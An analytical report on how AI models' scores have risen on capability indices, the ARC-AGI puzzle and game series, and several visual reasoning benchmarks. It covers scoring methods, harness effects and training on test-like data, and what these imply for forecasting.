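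The index, which corrects for each benchmark's difficulty and slope, provides a partial test of whether all-or-nothing scoring explains every sudden rise. If it did, the index should show steady progress, but Epoch AI's 2026 study found a one-off step when reasoning models arrived. The study found the same pattern in the time horizon published by METR, an AI evaluation group, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A scoring artifact on one benchmark could not produce a step in both measures.

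This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the scores in the index are themselves shares of fully correct answers, and the correction assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shape. If that shape is wrong, some of the distortion from scoring will remain in the index. The three measures that sped up also overlap in subject matter. The most reasonable reading is that models took a real step forward around the end of 2024, and that all-or-nothing scoring can also make ordinary progress look like such a step. On a visual test where scores are near the floor, the scoring effect alone is enough to explain a jump. The best way to check whether it does is to score the same answers with partial credit.

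### Where the curve fails

A single number for capability works best when models improve at everything together. Ho and colleagues found that their predictions explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors varied with the developer and the type of test. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. A developer that puts most of its effort into coding can therefore raise its models' capability index without improving much on a visual test.

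The mathematics scores show how large these differences can be. In Epoch AI's earlier fit, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had an index value of 135.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, had 136.2, yet the first scored 58% on OTIS Mock AIME and the second 22%. The differences are likely to be especially large on tests that are easy for people but hard for models, because the makers of these tests look for tasks on which models' visual ability lags behind their other abilities. Scores on such tests can stay flat while the index climbs, then rise quickly when a developer works on the missing skill, and the S-curve predicts neither the flat period nor the quick rise.

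Changing the setup can also change a score without any new training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 22% to 58% on that mathematics test when given a large reasoning budget. GPT-6 Astra went from 62.7% to 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 with a change of harness. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, a forecaster who overlooked that change would read the rise as 18 index points, or 15 months of progress. Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources with differing setups, and kept the highest when a model had several results. This may account for some of the scatter around the fitted curves and some of the apparent progress.

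Training aimed at one test similarly lifts its score above the curve. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with those on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, on a scale where the frontier gains about 0.55 units a year. The difference is less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This is reassuring about the index as a whole, but an average over nine or ten benchmarks could easily hide heavy training for one of them. Developers had published results on ARC-AGI, but not on GeoBench or the Visual Physics Comprehension Test.

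## The ARC-AGI puzzles, 2019 to 2026

The ARC-AGI series is the longest record of how AI models' scores change on a test that people find easy and the models initially fail. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, released the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. On every version, the best general-purpose models started at or near zero and later passed 85% in at least one test setup. Passing 85% took about five years on version 1 and less than six months on version 3.

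### What the solver sees

In a version 1 puzzle, the solver infers a rule from the example pairs and applies it to a new grid. In one simple puzzle, green outlines lie on a black background, and the rule is to fill every closed outline with yellow. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and use at most ten colours.

Version 2 keeps the format but combines several rules or gives shapes a meaning. A puzzle might contain a key that links the number of holes in a shape to a colour, so the solver has to count the holes in the other shapes and recolour them to match.

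In version 3's games, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player learns how they behave only by moving around. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

Every version follows the same design rule, "easy for humans, hard for AI". According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers' paper on the third version, its games rely only on knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go", which removes the models' advantage in learned facts. To rule out brute force, the designers also aimed for levels that a program pressing keys at random would win less than once in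 10,000 tries, apart from some opening levels.

To check that each candidate game was easy for people, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try it at a test centre in San Francisco, and kept the games that at least two of them beat. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten people attempted each version 2 puzzle. "Easy for humans" therefore means that some untrained people can solve a task, even if most do not.

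People solve these tasks by looking at them, but models often receive the grids as text. In version 3, the model receives each frame as 4,096 symbols, one for each cell. Its failures therefore don't come from misreading a photograph, as they did with the bookshelf in Humanity's Sixth Sense. The designers intended the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception, and one of their early results suggests that it does. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built, so it could evidently read the frames.

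The text format may still make the puzzles harder for models, since a symmetry that is obvious in a picture is difficult to spot in rows of digits. But the word "visual" describes how people take the test better than how models do. The series' history is good evidence about how fast models learn to find abstract rules, and weaker evidence about tests in which they must first interpret a photograph.

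### Version 1: five years near zero

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on version 1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet. With about 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%, at an estimated cost of $4,560 a puzzle.

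The rise was less sudden than these figures suggest, because programs written specially for the puzzles had been solving some of them for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of a private set by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples during the test. A forecaster who followed the best score of any system would have seen years of slow progress.

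OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 53% at its medium reasoning setting in ARC Prize's tests. That is still a jump from GPT-4o's 5%, but it is 22 points below the cheaper of the two preview results.

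Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed 90% by the end of 2025, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% in September 2026.

This history fits neither the fast-rise claim nor the lasting-limit claim well. Chollet argued that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to o3's score, and that the gain came from the new reasoning method. Non-reasoning models still scored poorly on version 1 in March 2026. Someone who said in 2022 that existing methods could not solve the puzzles was therefore right, but would have been wrong to expect the puzzles to stay unsolved for long. Scores of 0% to 5% could not be used to predict when a new method would arrive.

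### Version 2: from 3% to 85% in a year

When he announced the o3 result, Chollet suggested that o3 might score below 30% on version 2 even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95%. ARC Prize released version 2 on 24 March 2025. The released o3 scored about 3% on it that spring, and at its highest reasoning setting the model often failed to return an answer.

By December 2025, the best score for a model on its own was 37.6%, from Claude Opus 4.5, according to ARC Prize's review of the year. A system that made a model revise its answers repeatedly had reached 54%. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 a puzzle. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* notes that the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle. GPT-6 Astra reached 95.0% in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize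 figures quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The S-curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index would have predicted a smaller jump than the one that occurred. With the slope that Epoch AI estimated for the original ARC-AGI and general progress of 14 index points a year, a score of 3% should rise to about 37% after 12 months. The actual score was 85%. Models would have had to gain about 25 index points in the year to reach that score, unless version 2 has a steeper slope than version 1.

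Models passed the 62% success rate of ARC Prize's human participants on version 2 sometime between December 2025 and April 2026, about a year after its release. In November 2026, they were still a few points short of the "100% solvable" standard.

### How version 3 scores efficiency

A version 3 score depends on whether a model wins and how many actions it needs. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline for actions by the model's count and squares the result. A model that matches the baseline gets 100%, and one that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

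Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries one-fifteenth of the weight and the last carries one-third. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and a model finishes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 64% and 25%, so its score for the game is:

(1 × 100% + 2 × 64% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 20.2%

The scoring formula gives little credit for early progress, so a model can complete 60% of the levels and score only 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%, which a model could get by finishing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about four of the 55 hidden games. Scores climb quickly higher up, because a model that cuts its actions on a level from twice the baseline to the baseline quadruples its score on that level.

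Most people would not score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. The hidden games are harder, so an average tester would probably do worse on them.

### Version 3: from under 1% to 100%

In May 2026, two months after the test launched, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still scoring below 1%. ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs and found three recurring kinds of error, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented as the explanation for the low scores. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, which suggests that the low scores didn't reflect a lasting limit, even though the errors had recurred across two companies' models.

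| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

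The last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's results. On the standard harness alone, the best score rose 62 points between March and September. That is about twice the rise needed to count as a jump, in half the time allowed.

The standard harness carries forward only the model's visible notes, while the adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI said in July that the standard harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At 4,096 cells a frame, that limit holds about 40 frames, but some of Astra's games ran to several hundred.

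OpenAI first tried retained reasoning and compression on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI's explanation is that the model had to work out the game again at every turn under the standard harness.

ARC Prize's results for Astra fit that account. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning switched off. Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because with reasoning off it wrote more of its working in the visible notes, which that harness preserves.

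After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed both scores in one table, with a footnote on the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that these were different tests. The objection is sound, since the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55 when both models use the standard harness. But the title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings in July and reached only 38.3%, on easier games, so the harness cannot have produced 99.9% without a much better model.

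Whether a prediction comes true can depend on the harness. The prediction "A model will pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" had come true by September on the adapted harness, but not by early December on the standard one, where the best score was 81.2%. A low score may also rise with a change of harness, before anyone trains a new model. In spring 2026, it was useful for forecasters to ask whether the test withheld something that models normally rely on, which it did.

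ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests all companies' models the same way, and because it thinks a truly general AI should cope with a minimal interface. OpenAI replies that its models train and work with their reasoning retained. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided that developers state the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. The standard one is better for measuring a trend, since it changes less from model to model, while the adapted one is closer to what a user would get.

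### What Astra did in the games

ARC Prize's staff read Astra's runs and found that it turned each game into a compact set of symbols. In one game with sliding mechanisms, its notes included the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes in order. Other notes recorded the player's position and direction, or which button moved which part. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

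In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. In the maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then one for combat and one for the patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these runs as a different kind of evidence.

On the adapted harness at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win. Instead, once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. A model that works out one more game therefore gains nearly all of that game's points at once, which helps explain why scores rose so quickly.

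People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Small, purpose-built systems

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which entrants' programs run on limited hardware without internet access. In the 2026 results, which ARC Prize scheduled for 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen won the version 2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. According to Faisal, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%. No one won that version's $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100% according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

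*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry built on a freely downloadable Chinese model, which was compressed for the games to fit on a single graphics card. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. They save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, which keep this information after it drops out of the model's limited memory, much as the adapted harness preserves Astra's reasoning. The entry scored 87.22% on version 2 and 75.56% on version 3 on the competition's public leaderboards. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than any single one.

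These programs are built to solve ARC-AGI tasks, so ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard for general models. Their results show that a high score on version 2 evidently does not require broad ability. One model with only 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, yet o3 scored about 3% on the same kind of puzzle in 2025.

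### The argument from a 3% score

In spring 2025, o3's score on version 2 of the puzzles was used to argue against expecting human-level AI soon. Typical people with no training averaged about 60%, while o3, one of the best models in the world, scored 3%. The reasoning was that models must therefore be far from human-like generality. They had become only somewhat better over the previous two years and would probably improve only somewhat over the next two, so there was no reason to expect them to close the gap within five years. Under this argument, failing the puzzles proved that a model lacked general intelligence, but solving them would not prove that it had it.

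The claim about o3 holds up, since nothing that later models did shows that o3 was more general than it seemed. But the premise about the pace of progress was wrong, at least on this test, because it assumed that a large gap in scores would take a long time to close. The best score rose from 3% to 85% in a year and to about 95% within 18 months. Scores on version 3, cited in the argument beforehand as a further reminder of the models' limits, rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months on the harder of its two setups.

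The safeguard also has a problem. If failing a test makes human-level AI less likely to be near, then passing it must make that more likely, at least slightly. A critic who treats the 3% score as strong evidence that human-level AI is far off must therefore treat the 95% score as at least some evidence that it is near. The critic can consistently call passing weak evidence, because a model can pass in narrow ways, but then needs other grounds for saying that human-level AI is far off.

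ARC Prize points out that version 3 has fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A model can also match people on one test and trail them badly on another. A month after Astra nearly completed version 3, it was still about 40 points below people on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and says its tests measure the "residual gap" between that standard and current AI. When models close the gap on one version, the foundation looks for another. Chollet wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

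On this view, a score near zero at launch is a product of the design. It shows that a gap still exists somewhere, but doesn't show whether progress has slowed. How long each version takes to build and how long it lasts may be more informative. Version 2 had been in development since 2022, and models reached 85% on it in 13 months. Work on version 3 had begun by December 2024, 15 months before its release, and the test lasted five months on the adapted harness. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, built around tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people may not find inventing things easy, so the series may be moving away from its original rule.

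### Why the waits became shorter

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early score | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 3% (o3, spring 2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
| Wait until a score above 50% | about 5 years | about 8 months, with repeated revision of answers | about 5 months, on the standard harness |
| Wait until 85% or more | about 5 years | 13 months | about 5 months, on the adapted harness only |

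Faster general progress explains some of this. At the rate Epoch AI's index has risen since reasoning models arrived, progress that used to take five years would take a little over two. That is still much longer than 13 months, let alone five months.

The models available at each release also differed in ability. Chollet published version 1 before GPT-3 existed, when language models were far from solving such puzzles. ARC Prize designed versions 2 and 3 to be just too hard for models that could already reason. The waits may therefore have shortened largely because models needed to improve less, even though scores on all three versions began near 0%.

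Attention to the puzzles also grew. The 2020 competition offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. In 2026 the prizes totalled $2 million, and 8,466 teams entered the two contests. By the end of 2025 all four leading American developers were reporting ARC-AGI results for their models. A company that advertises a score has a reason to improve it, and OpenAI began its work on the harness because a low score puzzled its staff.

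Scores on version 2 may have risen quickly partly because it has the same format as version 1. A computer can check solutions, so a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train on the successful attempts. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code for colours, such as 3 for green, in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but the code also appears in public files and discussions, so its use does not establish how many points the data added.

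Scores rose fastest on version 3, and a shared format cannot explain this, because version 3 replaced puzzles with games, published only 25 of them and made the hidden ones deliberately different. Part of the reason may be the scoring. With version 1's slope, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would take about 28 index points, and models usually gain only about six in five months. A steeper slope would account for much of that difference, and version 3's slope would be steeper because its scoring squares efficiency and models either understand a game or don't. Developers had also spent the previous year training models to act over many steps in coding tools, which is closer to playing a game than to filling in a grid.

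Most likely, models were already closer to success when versions 2 and 3 came out, and general progress had sped up. Training on similar puzzles probably also helped on version 2, as did steep scoring on version 3. If so, the next test won't necessarily be beaten in under five months. It could take considerably longer if it is further from what developers already train for, or if its scores rise less steeply as models improve. The three versions also share a designer, a style and much of the same audience, so any base rate should count them as fewer than three independent cases.

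## Tests with photographs, clocks and diagrams since 2025

The ARC-AGI scores are a poor measure of how fast models are learning to read pictures. Five other tests require models to work from an image or a video, and progress has been uneven. On BabyVision, the best score went from about half right to nearly human level in six months, though with the help of code. On ZeroBench, the best models without tools still got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong after 17 months, even with five attempts at each.

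### Two forerunners from 2024

*BLINK* (2024), by Fu, Hu and colleagues, consists of multiple-choice questions based on 14 standard computer-vision tasks, such as judging which of two points is nearer to the camera. People averaged 95.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 51.3%. Guessing would have scored about 38%, so GPT-4V was only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. *Vision language models are blind* (2024), by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, tested models on simpler pictures, with questions such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The best of four models answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly, while the researchers expected people to answer all of them correctly.

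Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reported results on eight vision benchmarks when it launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and neither test was among them. Developers tend to drop a test once their models score about the same on it, but the omission doesn't show how well Kimi K3 would do on either test.

### ZeroBench: slow without tools

Scores on ZeroBench started at 0% on pass@1 in February 2025. *ZeroBench* reports that a year later the best scores were 19% on pass@5 (at least one correct answer in five attempts) and 6% on pass^5 (all five correct). A model is very unlikely to get six exact answers right in all five attempts by luck. Most of the remaining failures were errors in reading the picture, such as miscounting objects or missing details.

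Developers' own reports supply the pass@1 figures. AlphaNeural's *Kimi K2.5*, a copy of the specifications that Moonshot published in early 2026, lists 9% for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, 8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3% for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), these are averages over three runs, so they estimate pass@1. The best pass@1 score therefore rose by about nine percentage points in the first year, less than a third of what would count as a jump. Allowing up to 30 steps of tool use made little difference at that stage. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 12% and GPT-5.2's fell to 7%.

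By July 2026 tools mattered much more. Kimi gives these results for five models, all at high reasoning settings:

| Model | ZeroBench, pass@5 | ZeroBench with Python, pass@5 | BabyVision with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 41% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 34% | 81.2% |

The top ZeroBench score rose from 0% to 46% in 17 months, but the 0% was for one attempt without tools and the 46% was for five attempts with Python. At pass@5 without tools, the best score rose from 19% to 23% in about five months, a difference of four questions. The five models in the table also score within six points of one another without tools, far below the maximum, so scores in that setup had stagnated.

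### ClockBench: an odd ranking and a moving scale

Alek Safar released ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, he designed 36 clock faces with different numerals, orientations and backgrounds, and drew five clocks from each, making 180. Of these, 37 show impossible times, which the model has to identify. Each clock comes with four questions: read the time, add or subtract some time, turn a hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone.

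Five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% correctly. The median error was three minutes for people, an hour for the best model, and about three hours for the weakest, which is what random answers would produce on a 12-hour dial. The models' accuracy was 3.2% on clocks with Roman numerals. It was highest, at 23.6%, on clocks with only an hour hand, partly because Safar allowed a wider margin of error on them. When a model read the time correctly, it almost always got the other three questions right, which suggests that the difficulty was in reading the clock rather than calculating with the result.

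The ranking of models on ClockBench bears little relation to their general capability. As of May 2026, the test's results page, *Clock Bench*, listed Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct first with 39.4%, followed by GPT-5 Chat with 32.8% and Gemini 3 Pro with 28.9%. The versions of the top two that reason at length did far worse. The "Thinking" version of the Alibaba model scored 14.4%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 11.1%, the same as the more expensive GPT-5 Pro. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, by contrast, long reasoning raised models' scores from near zero.

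Some models' scores also changed after launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 13.3% to 18.9%, and GPT-5 at the high setting from 8.4% to 11.1%, probably because the later scores count more clocks. The launch scores match fractions of 143, the number of clocks that show a possible time (19 of 143 is 13.3%), and the later scores match fractions of 180 (34 of 180 is 18.9%). If the later scores include credit for spotting impossible times, a program that called every clock impossible would score 20.6%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

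The odd ranking holds despite this problem. Even if the Alibaba model and GPT-5 Chat had each identified all 37 impossible clocks, they would still have read 34 and 22 of the possible ones correctly. GPT-5 at the high setting got only 20 clocks right across both kinds.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, an annual survey of the field, put the best ClockBench score at about 50%. The best score at the test's launch in September 2025, roughly seven months earlier, was 13.3%. Much of the rise came from testing more models, including GPT-5 Chat, which OpenAI had released in August, before the test existed, and Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba released later in September. Measured from the best model available within weeks of the launch, the score rose from about 39% to 50%.

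### Rolling balls and children's puzzles

The Visual Physics Comprehension Test has 100 simple diagrams of a ball above a set of ramps, with three buckets at the bottom. The solver has to say which bucket the ball will land in. Epoch AI's *VPCT* reports that three volunteers each got all 100 right. The listed score for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, is 91%.

Guessing among three buckets gives a score of about 33%, so 91% becomes about 87% on a scale where guessing counts as zero. Some models were tested two or three times and others only once. For a single run of 100 questions, a score of 91% has a margin of error of nearly six points either way. Gemini 3 Pro was close to the human score but probably still below it. The same model read only 28.9% of the clocks on ClockBench correctly, although both tests use clean drawings and neither needs specialist knowledge.

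The prompt for the physics test also includes more help than most, with instructions to find the ball, note the obstacles, consider gravity and remember that the ball bounces a little. People don't need these hints. They could help a model that sees the diagram correctly but reasons carelessly, though not one that misjudges the slope of a ramp.

When BabyVision came out in January 2026, the best model scored 49.7% and adults scored 94.1%. Models did worst at following a line through a tangle and at spatial tasks such as picturing a solid shape from another side. When lines crossed, models often continued along the wrong one.

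Six months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, less than four points below the adults, and all five models in the table above scored over 80%. But these models could write and run Python code, whereas the models in January answered without it. Kimi's published results include scores both with and without Python for most other vision benchmarks, but only the score with Python for BabyVision. The gain of almost 41 points is therefore an upper estimate of how much the models themselves improved.

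In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% and counted it among the models within 10% of the leader. The top score on its list was therefore below 79%. This is consistent with a steady climb between January and July, but only if the setups match.

The result still counts against part of the claim that models face a lasting limit, which BabyVision had leaned towards in January. By July, general-purpose models with an ordinary programming tool had nearly matched adults. Whether models can do so without the tool is a separate question, and it matters more for judging how well they see than for judging what they can get done.

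### How Humanity's Sixth Sense was made

Guo and colleagues wanted questions whose answers are not visible in the picture. One asks why a person in a video stops running after a bus. Another asks what is written on a hidden beaker label, which the solver can work out because the labels next to it go up in equal steps. The questions cover four areas: what happened before or will happen next, how objects fit and move in space, what people intend, and what patterns or consequences a scene implies. Of the 522 questions, 288 use a photograph and 234 use a video clip. The median clip length is 76 seconds.

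Trained writers produced 3,466 questions. Three rounds of review cut these to 1,164, then 559, then 522, or 15.1% of the original set. Reviewers rejected a question if people could reasonably disagree about the answer, if it needed specialist knowledge, or if a sharp enlargement of one part of the picture would make the answer obvious. The described process has no step that removes questions because a model solved them, so selection is unlikely to explain the low scores.

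Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checks whether each answer contains every required point. A judge from one company could favour that company's models, so Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google regrade five models' answers. Each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of the answers, and Claude Opus 5 didn't favour itself.

### What the 25 models got wrong

Scores ranged from 21.0% for GPT-6 Luna to 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and 20 of the 25 models scored below 40%. Questions about people's intentions and social roles were the hardest area for 21 models and, by a small margin, for people, who scored 89.1% on them. Astra trailed people by 34 to 43 points in every area. People still scored 85.7% on the 63 questions where they said they were unsure.

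Almost none of the models' success came from guessing. Astra scored 6.6% when it answered without the pictures, getting 2.4% of the photograph questions and 11.7% of the video questions right. Most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented supporting details.

Video was harder than photographs for 23 of the 25 models, by 7.3 points on average. The setup may account for some of this gap. Astra receives a video as still frames, at most two per second and 500 in total, so for the longest clip, which runs 28 minutes, it gets one frame every 3.4 seconds. Raising the limit from 10 frames to 500 added 17.9 points to its video score. More frames might add a little more for long clips, but most clips fit within the limit at two frames per second.

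Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 53% | mistaking an object or a person's role, misjudging size or which way something faces |
| Inference of unseen facts | 41% | missing the decisive clue, miscounting hidden objects, misreading intentions |
| Reasoning | 5% | drawing the wrong conclusion from facts the model had correctly identified |

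More than half of the failures were therefore errors about visible things, even though reviewers had tried to remove every question that tested only eyesight. Models often misread the scene before they reached the part of the question that requires insight. On questions about whether something fits or can be reached, such as the library shelf question, most failures were misjudgements of size.

Models from different companies also tend to fail in the same way. On questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Shared errors like these keep a filtered test hard for new models, but they appeared here without such filtering.

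Letting models crop and enlarge the images reduced some kinds of error but not others. Across four combinations of model and harness, failures to notice a clue fell from 154 to 110. Models also wrongly assumed that two things overlapping in the picture were lined up in space. These errors hardly changed, from 102 to 101, because enlarging a flat image adds no information about depth.

Thinking for longer had mixed effects. On questions about what had happened before a photograph was taken, Astra's score went from 48% to 64%, then 50%, then 56%, as the testers raised its reasoning effort. Guo and colleagues take results like these as a sign that deliberate reasoning isn't what the test mainly measures. The small share of reasoning failures supports this view, but the swings in score are weak evidence for it, because the category has 50 questions and Astra tried each one once at each setting.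 The 14-point drop amounts to seven questions.

Astra, the best model overall, scored 22% at its highest setting on 27 questions about what someone or something could reach, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. Claude Opus 5.5 can therefore already answer at least some of the questions that Astra gets wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a limit common to all current methods.

### Scores that rose before the test existed

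GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in July 2026, scored 30.0% on Humanity's Sixth Sense. GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 53.6%. Both came out before the test did, so neither company policy nor training aimed at this particular test can explain the difference of almost 24 points. The two models do belong to different product lines, however, and GPT-6 Sol scored only 31.2%. Comparing models within the same line gives a fairer picture:

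| Line of models | Earlier model | Later model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 23.5% (4.8) | 44.6% (5.5) | 21.1 |
| GPT Sol | 30.0% (5.6) | 46.6% (6.1) | 16.6 |
| Muse Spark | 24.5% (1.2) | 37.4% (1.3) | 12.9 |
| Gemini Flash | 32.6% (3.5) | 41.6% (3.8) | 9.0 |
| Claude Fable | 34.5% (5) | 40.8% (5.1) | 6.3 |
| GPT Luna | 21.6% (5.6) | 21.0% (6) | −0.6 |

Five of the six lines, made by four companies, improved. The reasoning settings differ slightly between some versions, but not enough to suggest that they explain the whole pattern. GPT Luna did not improve, so a new generation doesn't guarantee a better score.

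The wide gap announced in October 2026 had been shrinking for months before anyone measured it. A forecaster who sees only the launch score could conclude that models had made no progress on this kind of question. This is easy to check because the results table for a new test usually includes older models as well as current ones. The older scores give a trend on the day the test is released, from models whose developers could not have trained on the questions.

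Too little time has passed since the launch to tell whether the trend will hold. Gemini 4 Argon's 55.4% on the Scale Labs leaderboard is too close to Astra's score to count as a gain.

### Which tests moved fast

| Test | People | Best score near release | Later best score | Setup of the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroBench | not designed to be easy | 0% pass@1 (February 2025) | 23% pass@5 (July 2026) | no tools |
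| ZeroBench | not designed to be easy | 0% pass@1 (February 2025) | 46% pass@5 (July 2026) | Python |
| ClockBench | 89.1%, later 90.7% | 13.3% (September 2025) | about 50% (AI Index 2026) | later count may include impossible clocks |
| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | 100% | guessing earns 33% | 91% (Gemini 3 Pro) | one to three runs |
| BabyVision | 94.1% | 49.7%, no tools (January 2026) | 90.5% (July 2026) | Python |
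| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 93.1% | 53.6% (October 2026) | 55.4% (October 2026) | no tools |

Scores rose fastest on BabyVision, subject to the reservation about Python. The physics test is nearly solved, but it has only one late score, so how long that took is unknown. Progress has been slow on ZeroBench without tools and on ClockBench since its first month. Humanity's Sixth Sense is too new to classify, but the models released before it were improving at a moderate to fast pace.

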